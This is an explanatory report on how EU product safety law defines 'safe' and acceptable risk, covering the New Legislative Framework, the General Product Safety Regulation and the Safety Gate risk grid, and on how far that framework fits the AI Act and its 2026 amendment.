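# What "safety" means in product safety law, and how far that meaning applies to AI

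## How European product safety law works

European product safety law sets the conditions under which manufacturers may sell goods in the European Union, and "safe" is a technical term in it. When an engineer certifies a passenger lift as safe, the claim is about one machine in a known kind of use, and it is backed by a file that a public authority can demand to see. An AI company that calls its model safe may mean that the model refuses dangerous requests, or that the company's own tests found nothing alarming. The company will usually have chosen both the tests and the pass mark. This report covers the lift engineer's sense of "safe" and how much of AI it can apply to.

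EU lawmakers based the core of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on product safety law. The law professors Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, group the Act with the EU's rules on children's toys and elevators.

### Two layers of law

EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, divides the rules for non-food products into two layers. The upper layer consists of laws for particular kinds of product, such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and protective equipment. Lawyers call these laws "harmonised" because they impose the same requirements in every member state, so a toy that is lawful in Portugal is also lawful in Poland.

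The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied since 13 December 2024. It replaced a 2001 directive that lawmakers considered out of date, partly because of AI and connected devices. It covers consumer products that have no specific EU safety law, such as bookcases, and risks that a specific law leaves unaddressed. EU-OSHA calls it a "safety net". Manufacturers must analyse a product's risks and draw up technical documentation before they sell it. If they later learn that the product is dangerous, they must take corrective measures and alert the authorities through an EU system called Safety Gate. Under the Regulation's general legal test, a product is safe if its risks in normal or reasonably foreseeable use are low enough to accept. The Regulation does not cover machines that only factories buy and use, because it protects consumers.

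### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

Until the mid-1980s, European lawmakers tended to write technical detail into laws, product by product, and progress was slow. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach, under which a law contains only the essential requirements and European standards organisations work out the technical detail. According to a legislative summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's files, the change sped up harmonisation and let whole industrial sectors trade freely across borders.

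It worked less well as a system of control. A European Commission staff paper (2011) describes a review that found a significant number of non-compliant products still reaching the market. Some of the independent bodies that check products before sale were doing unsatisfactory work. The laws were also inconsistent with one another, which made things needlessly complicated for manufacturers and authorities.

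The remedy was the New Legislative Framework, a package that Parliament and the Council (where the member states' governments sit) adopted on 9 July 2008. According to the European Commission's *New legislative framework* page, it now consists of three acts. Regulation (EC) 765/2008 governs accreditation, the official recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, added later, governs market surveillance. The third act, Decision 768/2008/EC, replaced a 1993 decision, according to EU Monitor's *Decision 2008/768* (2008). It is a template of definitions, duties and procedures that lawmakers copy into each new product law. A lift company can therefore breach the Lifts Directive, whose articles follow the Decision's wording, but not the Decision itself. The Commission lists 30 laws that follow the template, on subjects from fireworks to fertiliser, and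 the AI Act is one of them.

### The sequence, with a lift as the example

A product goes through roughly the same steps under each of these laws. Passenger lifts, for example, are covered by Directive 2014/33/EU, under which the installer is the company responsible for the lift's design and manufacture as well as its installation.

The law begins with essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve but not how to achieve it. For example, the Lifts Directive requires lifts to have devices that stop the car from falling freely if the power or a component fails, but it does not prescribe a brake design.

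Harmonised standards supply that kind of detail. Three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write them at the Commission's request. These are private bodies, as Kaminski and Selbst point out, although EU law governs their work. For passenger lifts the main standard is EN 81-20. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but an installer who chooses another design has to show, without that presumption, that it meets the requirements.

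The next step is conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the lift meets the requirements. For many products the manufacturer may do this alone, but a lift needs a notified body, an independent, usually private organisation that a member state has designated for the task after checking its competence. If the assessment succeeds, the installer signs a declaration of conformity and fixes the CE marking in the lift car. The marking is the company's own statement that the product complies, and by making it the company accepts responsibility. People often mistake the marking for an official seal of approval.

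Public authorities act mainly after that. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which inspect products, demand documentation, and can order a company to withdraw a product from the supply chain or recall it from users. Under this framework, a lift reaches the market without approval from any government department. The system relies on the company's evidence, on the notified body where the law requires one, and on the threat of later checks.

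This division of labour works fairly well for lifts, because engineers have long agreed on what a dangerous fall is and how to test a brake. But Kaminski and Selbst think that, for AI, it threatens both the substance of the rules and their legitimacy. They call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton", a hard shell of law around a soft interior of technical standards. Their worry has some force, because private committees decide much of what the legal requirements mean in practice.

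The Commission evaluated the framework, drawing on almost 200 replies to a targeted consultation and 125 to a public one. It judged the framework effective and efficient but questioned its continuing relevance, in particular its fit with digital products and complex value chains. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it planned to revise the framework together with the market surveillance and standardisation rules in a single European Product Act, which it expected to propose in the third quarter of 2026. In a June briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still treated the proposal as forthcoming.

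### Where the AI Act fits

Under recital 9 of the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 9*, the rules for high-risk AI should be consistent with all three acts of the New Legislative Framework. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that the roles are also similar. The provider takes the manufacturer's place. A provider is any person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities have their usual roles.

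The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is a new supervisor with the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It received this role in its present form from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI (hereafter "the 2026 amendment"). A chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model will normally come under the AI Office, while a hiring tool that a different company builds on the same model stays with a national authority. The exceptions are mainly for sectors that already have a specialised supervisor.

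The Act's obligations vary with the type of AI. Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, inferring workers' emotions. The product safety sequence does not apply to these practices, so no assessment or CE marking can make them lawful. The 2026 amendment added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These two prohibitions still reflect product safety thinking, because a provider can fall under them without intending such output if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards against it.

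High-risk systems carry the full set of product safety duties. A system can become high-risk by two routes.

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the product laws in Annex I of the Act. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. An AI system that monitors a lift's brakes and stops the car when it detects a fault is high-risk, because it is there to prevent injury and a third party, called a notified body, must assess lifts. Software that predicts passenger demand to shorten waiting times would normally not be high-risk, unless its failure could endanger someone. Annex I leaves out many of the 30 laws on the Commission's list, such as those on measuring instruments and batteries.

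The other route, through Article 6(2), covers uses listed in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. A program that ranks job applicants has no separate product law of the kind that covers toys or lifts, so the AI Act itself serves as its product law. A provider may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people.

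Chapter V of the AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers added it after the release of ChatGPT, when the Commission's 2021 proposal was already under negotiation, and it fits poorly with the rest of the Act. Kaminski and Selbst trace the difficulty to the original design, which was based on one company developing a system and another using it for a particular purpose. A model that can do almost anything does not fit that arrangement. Chapter V and the Act's other rules can both apply to a single application. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. If a company builds its agent on someone else's model, the law treats the model and the agent separately. The model's provider has duties under Chapter V, and the agent's provider has the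 high-risk duties of Chapter III if the agent's use calls for them.

### Reading the rules: recitals and the Blue Guide

Since the AI Act reuses the framework's vocabulary, lawyers can use older guidance to interpret it. The most important is the Commission's Blue Guide, a notice last revised in 2022 that explains, for all sectors, what terms such as "placing on the market" mean and who counts as a manufacturer. Lawmakers expected readers of the AI Act to use it, since Recital 64 refers to the New Legislative Framework "as clarified in" that notice (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 64*).

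The Blue Guide is not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law is final, may read a term differently. Recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, are not binding on their own either, but they carry more weight than the Blue Guide because Parliament and the Council adopted them with the text and the Court interprets articles in light of their purpose. Where the articles and recitals do not settle a term's meaning and no court has ruled on it, the Blue Guide is usually the best evidence of how authorities will understand the term. It was written mostly with physical goods in mind, so it helps less with some of the harder AI questions.

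### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. In the current version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Section A lists eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B lists nine, mostly on transport, such as those on cars, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. Many of these sectors have long had their own systems in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle or aircraft before anyone may sell it.

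For a high-risk system under a Section A law, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and the provider addresses them in the conformity assessment that the sector law already requires. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems under Section B laws from nearly all of the Act. For example, an AI braking system in a car can count as high-risk, but the Act's high-risk requirements do not bind its maker directly. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector.

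The boundary between Sections A and B was one of the main disputes over the 2026 amendment. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. The Council of the European Union (2026) recorded in an April negotiating paper that governments did not support such "radical change in the regulatory architecture". The final amendment moved only the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Lawmakers set a stronger condition for machinery than for cars or aircraft. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

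The AI Act's requirements for products under Section A may become lighter too. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a sector law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it can then limit the Act's overlapping requirements. The official headings don't reliably show which laws are in which section. They assign laws based on the New Legislative Framework to Section A and other laws to Section B, but Section B now includes the laws on machinery and marine equipment, which are both on the Commission's list of framework laws.

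### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The dates below come from the amended text and the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter on general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies and governance; most penalties |
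| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Lawmakers postponed both dates because the standards and guidance that providers needed were late, and the national authorities meant to supervise providers were not ready on time.

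Models already on the market get further relief. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This helps a lift manufacturer, whose design may stay the same for years, more than a software company that reworks its product every few months. How much it helps software companies will depend largely on which updates authorities regard as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

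In December 2026, the installer of a lift with AI in its braking system must comply fully with the Lifts Directive but has no high-risk duties yet under the AI Act. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants has no high-risk duties at that point either, and its duties begin at the end of 2027.

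## What makes a product "safe": hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A kitchen knife is a hazard whether it is in a locked drawer or a toddler's hand, but the risk is much higher in the toddler's hand. Product safety law allows shops to sell hazardous products unless their risk is too high.

Software can be hazardous too. For example, an app that uses a language model to guide people through recipes can give instructions that leave chicken undercooked. Whether the app is "safe" depends on how likely such mistakes are, how badly they could hurt people, and how much of that risk is acceptable.

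### The legal definition, phrase by phrase

The main definition is in Article 3(2) of the General Product Safety Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023). It has five parts.

The first limits the assessment to "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The maker of the cooking app cannot assume that every user reads the instructions, but it need not plan for every bizarre use.

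The next phrase, "including the actual duration of use", could refer to a product's whole working life or to the length of a single session. The Regulation does not specify which, and the difference matters for AI. If a chatbot's safeguards weaken over a conversation of several hours, and people do talk to it for that long, tests of short exchanges are poor evidence that it is safe.

A safe product presents either no risk, which is rare, or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". A knife has to cut, so the risk from its edge is acceptable, but a loose handle adds risk without helping anyone cut. This standard is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. A cooking app does not need to discuss drug doses, but a general assistant arguably does. The more uses a company claims for its product, the more risks it can describe as compatible with those uses.

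The remaining risk must also be "considered acceptable". The definition does not name the person who does the considering.

Finally, any remaining risk must be consistent with "a high level of protection of the health and safety of consumers". A product whose risk is as low as its use allows still fails the test if that risk is too high, and the company cannot defend it by showing that no better design exists. The Commission reads "health" here to include mental health.

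Article 3(3) defines a dangerous product as any product that is not a safe product, so there is no middle category. A "serious risk" is one that requires rapid intervention by the authorities, even if its effects are not immediate. A product can therefore be dangerous without presenting a serious risk.

### What an assessment must consider

Article 6 lists eight aspects that an assessment must consider. Some are traditional, such as a product's design, its warnings, the people likely to use it, and whether a child might mistake it for food. Others are more relevant to connected products. An assessor must consider how products affect one another, including separate items that change or complete the way a product works. An app that controls an oven is therefore part of the oven's assessment, even if another company makes the app. The assessor must also consider cybersecurity where an attack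 could affect safety.

The last aspect on the list is a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", which are considered where the nature of the product requires it. Suppose the cooking app learns its users' tastes. Someone who likes pink meat may be given shorter and shorter cooking times, and a test of the app on the day of sale would miss this. The maker therefore has to consider in advance how learning could change the app's advice. The Regulation does not prohibit learning or specify how to test for it.

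According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the Regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. It can also apply to the self-learning features of an electrical appliance if the specific law on such appliances does not cover those features.

Under Article 6(2), an authority cannot call a product dangerous just because the company could have made it safer or a rival sells a less risky one. If one cooking app gives harmful advice twice as often as its competitor, the authority still has to show that the first app's own risk is too high. Otherwise, every improvement by one company would make its competitors' products unlawful.

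This is slightly at odds with "minimum risks" in the definition, and it leaves some room for comparison with other products. Where no recognised standard gives a presumption of safety, Article 8 requires assessors to consider the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect, both of which tend to change as competitors improve. A much safer rival can therefore influence the assessment, but it cannot decide it alone.

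### Tolerable risk and unreasonable risk

Engineers use a similar definition. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for people who draft safety standards. The Guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and the Guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The first edition used nearly the same definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

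The Guide says that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It recommends avoiding the word as a label where possible and writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By the same logic, a developer that blocks instructions for making explosives would do better to describe that function than to advertise a "safe model".

Guide 51 is more explicit than the Regulation about the trade-offs. Tolerable risk can depend on cost effectiveness, suitability for purpose, and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Committees should review the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes improvements affordable. This complements Article 6(2). Better technology does not by itself make an existing product dangerous, but it can lead to a stricter standard for everyone. For electrical energy storage equipment, the IEC recommends defining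 intolerable risk case by case.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission issue a mandatory safety standard only if the standard is reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk" of injury. Congress did not define the phrase. In *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a dispute over rules for bicycles, a federal appeals court treated it as a balancing test. The severity of the possible injury, weighted by its likelihood, must outweigh the rule's burden on manufacturers and consumers. Since 1981 the Act has also required the agency to find that a standard's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

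The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident happens. Under this definition, a driver-assistance system that occasionally brakes for no reason is unsafe only if the resulting risk is unreasonable, which depends on how often it does so and what happens to the cars behind.

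Each of these definitions allows a safe product to carry some risk and requires a judgement about how much is acceptable. They differ mainly in who has to justify what. The American consumer agency must justify a mandatory standard before imposing it, and must consider the cost. An EU manufacturer must ensure that its product is safe before selling it, even if no specific standard exists, and the definition in Article 3(2) does not mention cost.

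### The AI Act's version

The AI Act does not define a "safe" AI system, but it does define risk. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and is nearly the same as the Regulation's.

The judgement about acceptable risk comes in Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. The 2026 amendment did not change this article. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the process has four steps:

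1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in the first step.

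The provider has to repeat these steps and keep them up to date. For the AI that monitors a lift's brakes, the obvious risk is that it misses a fault. Data from installed lifts may later reveal another, such as false alarms that trap passengers between floors.

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after protective measures, be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A system can therefore fail this requirement because of many small risks that would each be acceptable alone. The article also sets an order of priority that closely follows Guide 51. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those it cannot eliminate. It should also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Guide 51 puts design first because protective devices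 can fail and people may ignore instructions.

Lawyers disagree about whether "acceptable" allows a provider to weigh costs. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but lawmakers dropped those words. Supporters of cost–benefit analysis take this as a sign that it is allowed, and add that the Act also aims to support innovation. But "technically feasible" is an engineering test, and an expensive fix can still meet it. The wording seems to let providers consider cost when choosing between adequate measures, but to give them much less room to skip a feasible design change just because it is too expensive.

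Article 9(3) is more troubling because it limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. It sensibly excludes the risk that a building owner neglects a lift's cables, which an AI provider cannot repair. But read literally, it also excludes a fault in the AI itself that the provider knows about but does not know how to reduce. The provider could then find the residual risk acceptable after leaving out its worst component.

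A court would probably resist that reading, because the Act aims at a high level of protection. The exclusion may also be narrow in practice, because a mechanical backup or a clear warning reduces most risks somewhat, and Article 82 lets authorities act against a compliant system that still presents a risk. Even so, Article 9(3) gives providers an argument they lack under the General Product Safety Regulation, which treats a product as dangerous if it has a high risk that nobody can reduce.

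Article 9 sets no number for acceptable risk. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the intended purpose. The provider of the lift monitor might decide that the monitor may miss at most one brake fault in 100,000. Without a standard, the provider chooses its own pass mark, but must do so before seeing the results.

### A worked example with the Safety Gate method

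EU law has a numerical scale for product risk, but it serves a narrower purpose. When national authorities find a dangerous product, they use the method in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) to decide how serious the risk is. If the risk is serious, they must alert the other member states through Safety Gate. A "low" rating does not establish that a product is safe under Article 3(2).

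The authority first writes a harm scenario, a chain of three to five steps leading from the product to the injury. It estimates the probability of each step and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the harm over the product's lifetime. It then places the injury on one of four levels. Level 1 needs only first aid. Level 2 may require a hospital visit, and any effect on a person's functioning lasts no more than six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay with longer or permanent effects. Level 4 covers severe disability and harm that is or could be fatal. The following grid gives the rating.

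| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 (minor) | Level 2 (moderate) | Level 3 (severe) | Level 4 (life-threatening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
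| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Here is one scenario for the cooking app, with invented probabilities for a single user. The app fails to warn that a pan handle is hot (1 in 2), the user grabs it (1 in 2) and suffers a burn that needs only cold water (4 in 5). The probability of this minor injury is 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 1/5, so the risk rates as medium.

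In another scenario, the app gives unsafe instructions for preserving vegetables (1 in 1,000), the user follows them and eats from a contaminated jar (1 in 50), and the food poisoning is fatal (1 in 10). The probability of death is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000. The grid rates a fatal injury at that probability as medium risk, the same level as the burn, which is 100,000 times as likely.

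The app as a whole also rates as medium, because the authority uses the highest rating among the scenarios. It does not add the ratings up, so an app with twenty medium scenarios would still rate as medium. Article 9(5) of the AI Act is stricter, since it requires a judgement about overall risk.

The rating is only as reliable as the estimates. If the authority thought that 1 user in 5, rather than 1 in 50, would eat from a contaminated jar, the probability of death would be 1 in 50,000 and the rating would rise to high. *Safety Gate*, a page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health (BAuA), called product risk assessment "a subjective process" even with the earlier version of this method. The first probability in the chain may be the hardest to defend for an AI system that behaves differently from one user to the next.

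### An accident that kills thousands

Suppose a home-energy app has a rare fault that could black out a region and kill 5,000 people. The chance that any one copy causes this in its lifetime is 1 in 2 million. The severity is level 4 and the probability is below 1 in a million, so the rating is low. The scale gives the same severity level and rating to an equally probable fault that electrocutes a single user.

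The expected number of deaths differs by a factor of 5,000. For the blackout, it is 5,000 divided by 2 million, or 1 death per 400 copies. A product with a 1 in 400 chance of killing its own user would be rated as a serious risk.

The grid also leaves out the number of copies sold. If the company sells a million copies and they fail independently, each copy still rates as low risk, but the chance that at least one causes the blackout is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 39%.

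An authority can avoid this result in a few ways. In exceptional cases, it may depart from the severity levels if it explains why. It may also presume a serious risk without using the grid where severe or fatal harm is "probable" and consumers cannot reasonably protect themselves, but a 1-in-2-million event hardly fits that description. For products under the harmonised laws, it can assess harm to other interests, such as public security. The top severity level for such harm is a large negative effect that is irreversible in several aspects, again with no separate level for the scale of the harm.

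The omission is understandable in a system designed for products like toasters and toys. Ruohonen (2021) observed in *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* that consumer products do not cause large-scale accidents of the kind seen in the chemical industry, although they often harm more people in total. Risk scales can include larger accidents, however. An example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance has a severity band of one to ten "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", and a scale of that kind can extend to thousands.

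The gap is in the Safety Gate scale more than in the legal definition of risk. Article 3(4) of the Regulation refers to the "degree of severity" of a harm, and that wording does not prevent an authority or court from treating 5,000 deaths as worse than one. But they would have to do so without guidance from the grid, and their estimate of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe may be little better than a guess.

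### Who decides what is acceptable

Several bodies share the decision about how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers require a "high level of protection" and leave others to define it in measurable terms. For consumer products, the Commission specifies which safety requirements a European standard must cover, and the standards organisations write the detail. Meeting the standard gives a presumption of safety. If no such standard exists, meeting national safety rules can give the same presumption. In practice, the committee that sets the limit on a toaster's surface temperature decides what risk of burns is acceptable for most toasters.

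If there is no standard or national rule, as for many AI features, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the product is safe. It does this in its own risk analysis, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years. Market surveillance authorities can disagree with the manufacturer, and they can act even against a product that meets a recognised standard if there is evidence that it is dangerous. Courts can review the authorities' decisions.

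Article 2(5) of the General Product Safety Regulation requires due account of the precautionary principle. The European Commission explains that businesses must take precautions when there is reason to doubt a product's effect on human health. They should do this as early as the design stage. If a product gives dangerous advice in a test and nobody can explain why, the company should investigate before release rather than wait for the first injury. Guide 51 supports this approach by noting that a small number of accidents does not necessarily mean a low risk. Article 9 of the AI Act has no clause equivalent to Article 2(5), but its duty to look for foreseeable risks encourages similar caution.

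Precautionary measures must rest on some evidence of risk, and the acceptable level of risk need not be zero. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the science was uncertain, but held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under that approach, a laboratory test in which a model repeatedly gives dangerous instructions would probably justify precautions, while an argument without evidence that some future model might do so probably would not.

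## Which harms count as safety harms

Product safety law developed around physical injury and property damage, but AI systems often harm people in other ways. A chatbot may worsen a user's mental state, for example, and a hiring program may reject people because of their sex. EU lawmakers and the Commission have widened the list of protected interests, but more in some laws than in others.

Laws differ even on which of the older interests they protect. The General Product Safety Regulation defines a safe product by the health and safety of consumers, without mentioning property. The AI Act includes property in its definition of a safety component, so an AI heating controller that could burn down an empty building may count as a safety component.

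### Mental health

In its November 2025 guidelines on the Regulation, the European Commission follows the World Health Organization in treating mental health as part of health. A product's design and foreseen use should not create risks for consumers' cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Environmental risks count only if they also threaten consumers' health and safety.

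Poor sleep is a low threshold that many games and phones would meet. Manufacturers have to include this effect in their risk analysis, though it does not make all of these products dangerous. The reference to cognitive abilities could matter more for AI. If pupils who relied on a tutoring app became worse at solving problems without it, the company would arguably have to assess that as a health risk. The Commission does not specify how large or lasting the loss must be, and its guidelines are not binding.

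The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set a higher threshold in explaining when the failure of an AI component "endangers" health, safety or property. Harm to health includes illness, injury, chronic disease and mental harm, such as psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks. Reputational harm, purely financial loss and mere inconvenience do not count. An AI system that schedules a household's heating is therefore not a safety component if its failure would only raise the bills, whereas one that controls a gas burner is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

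Much of the gap between these two documents comes from their different purposes. A manufacturer has to consider every health risk of a consumer product, whereas the draft guidelines help to decide which AI systems should be subject to the heavier high-risk duties. Trauma is only an example, so milder mental harm is not expressly excluded, although a few nights of bad sleep would probably not count. The exclusion of financial loss applies only to the safety component test. Under a different part of the Act, a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk even though the harm it does is largely financial.

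### How fundamental rights entered the AI Act

Credit scoring is on the high-risk list because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Article 1 provides for a high level of protection of health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection" (quoted in Mantelero (2026), *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*). The Charter is the EU's bill of rights and covers privacy, non-discrimination and free expression, among other rights. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act does not specify which of these rights AI may affect, so it potentially covers all of them.

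This combination was new for a product law. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article, calls it an "innovative triptych". Lawmakers justified it by pointing out that AI systems can be opaque and complex, depend heavily on data and act with some autonomy, all of which can affect people's rights.

Lawmakers added rights to the list of things to protect but kept most of the product safety procedure. The provider of a hiring tool looks for risks of discrimination in the same Article 9 process that a lift company uses for brake faults, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. Kaminski and Selbst see a difference in how seriously the AI Act treats the results, since a third party checks AI in products such as lifts, whereas providers of systems that mainly affect rights generally certify their own.

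Product laws protected some interests other than safety before the AI Act. The European Commission mentions the use of radio spectrum and electromagnetic compatibility, which means that one device should not disturb another. Critics therefore cannot object simply that the framework covered only injuries. However, engineers can measure radio interference against an agreed limit, and no such limit exists for lost privacy.

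### The objection from structure

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid of two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights protection. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. They organise the argument around three themes from the study of law and technology: the pacing problem (technology tends to change faster than law), the regulatory lens (roughly, how a regulator's framing of a problem affects which solutions it considers), and institutional path dependence (institutions tend to keep working as they did before). Their 2023 working paper on the draft Act had "a mismatch between means and ends" in place of the regulatory lens.

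They expect practical and theoretical problems that authorities will have to address when implementing the Act and lawmakers in future legislation, but they do not claim that the combination is bound to fail.

Product safety law permits a risk if it is estimated to be low enough. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the test in EU fundamental rights law is usually whether someone has violated a right, and that such violations are rarely quantifiable. These rights can be limited, but the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right.

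Suppose a school wants to scan pupils' faces at the entrance. A product safety engineer would ask how often the system misidentifies a child and what happens when it does. A human rights lawyer would also ask whether the school needs to scan faces at all. A system that never made a mistake would satisfy the engineer but could still intrude disproportionately on pupils' privacy.

### Products or bureaucratic processes

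Kaminski and Selbst go further and question the decision to treat AI systems as products. They compare many high-risk systems to bureaucratic processes for making decisions about people, but think lawmakers have regulated these systems like elevators or toys.

A lift works in much the same way in every building, but the effect of a program that scores welfare claims for possible fraud depends on the data the agency enters, whether officials ever overrule the score, and whether a claimant can appeal. A test before sale would miss most of these factors. The claimant is also neither the buyer nor the user of the program. When the EU's data protection regulators reviewed the 2021 draft of the AI Act, they called the absence of affected individuals from the text a "blind spot".

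Kaminski and Selbst also worry about who will enforce the Act, because market surveillance authorities know product safety but may know little about the case law on fundamental rights. Early national plans varied widely. Finland gave a central role to its transport and communications agency, and Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which have more experience with rights.

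People harmed by a system have few remedies under the AI Act itself. They can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act does not give them a right to sue the provider or the authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights to sue, and national courts have referred many of the resulting questions to the Court of Justice. Kaminski and Selbst expect fewer cases about rights under the AI Act to reach that court.

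### Other laws and the fundamental rights impact assessment

One reply to these objections is that the AI Act was never meant to be the only law protecting rights. People can still go to court under the Charter, the GDPR and the laws against discrimination. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product safety approach. The reply is weaker where people do not know what happened to them. An applicant who never learns that a program rejected them is unlikely to sue, so checks before sale matter more in such cases.

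Lawmakers also responded to the data protection regulators' criticism by adding Article 27, which requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and set out what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment partly answers the objection about bureaucratic processes, because it examines how a particular organisation will use a system.

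The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment starts on 2 December 2027. The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to send the results to the market surveillance authority.

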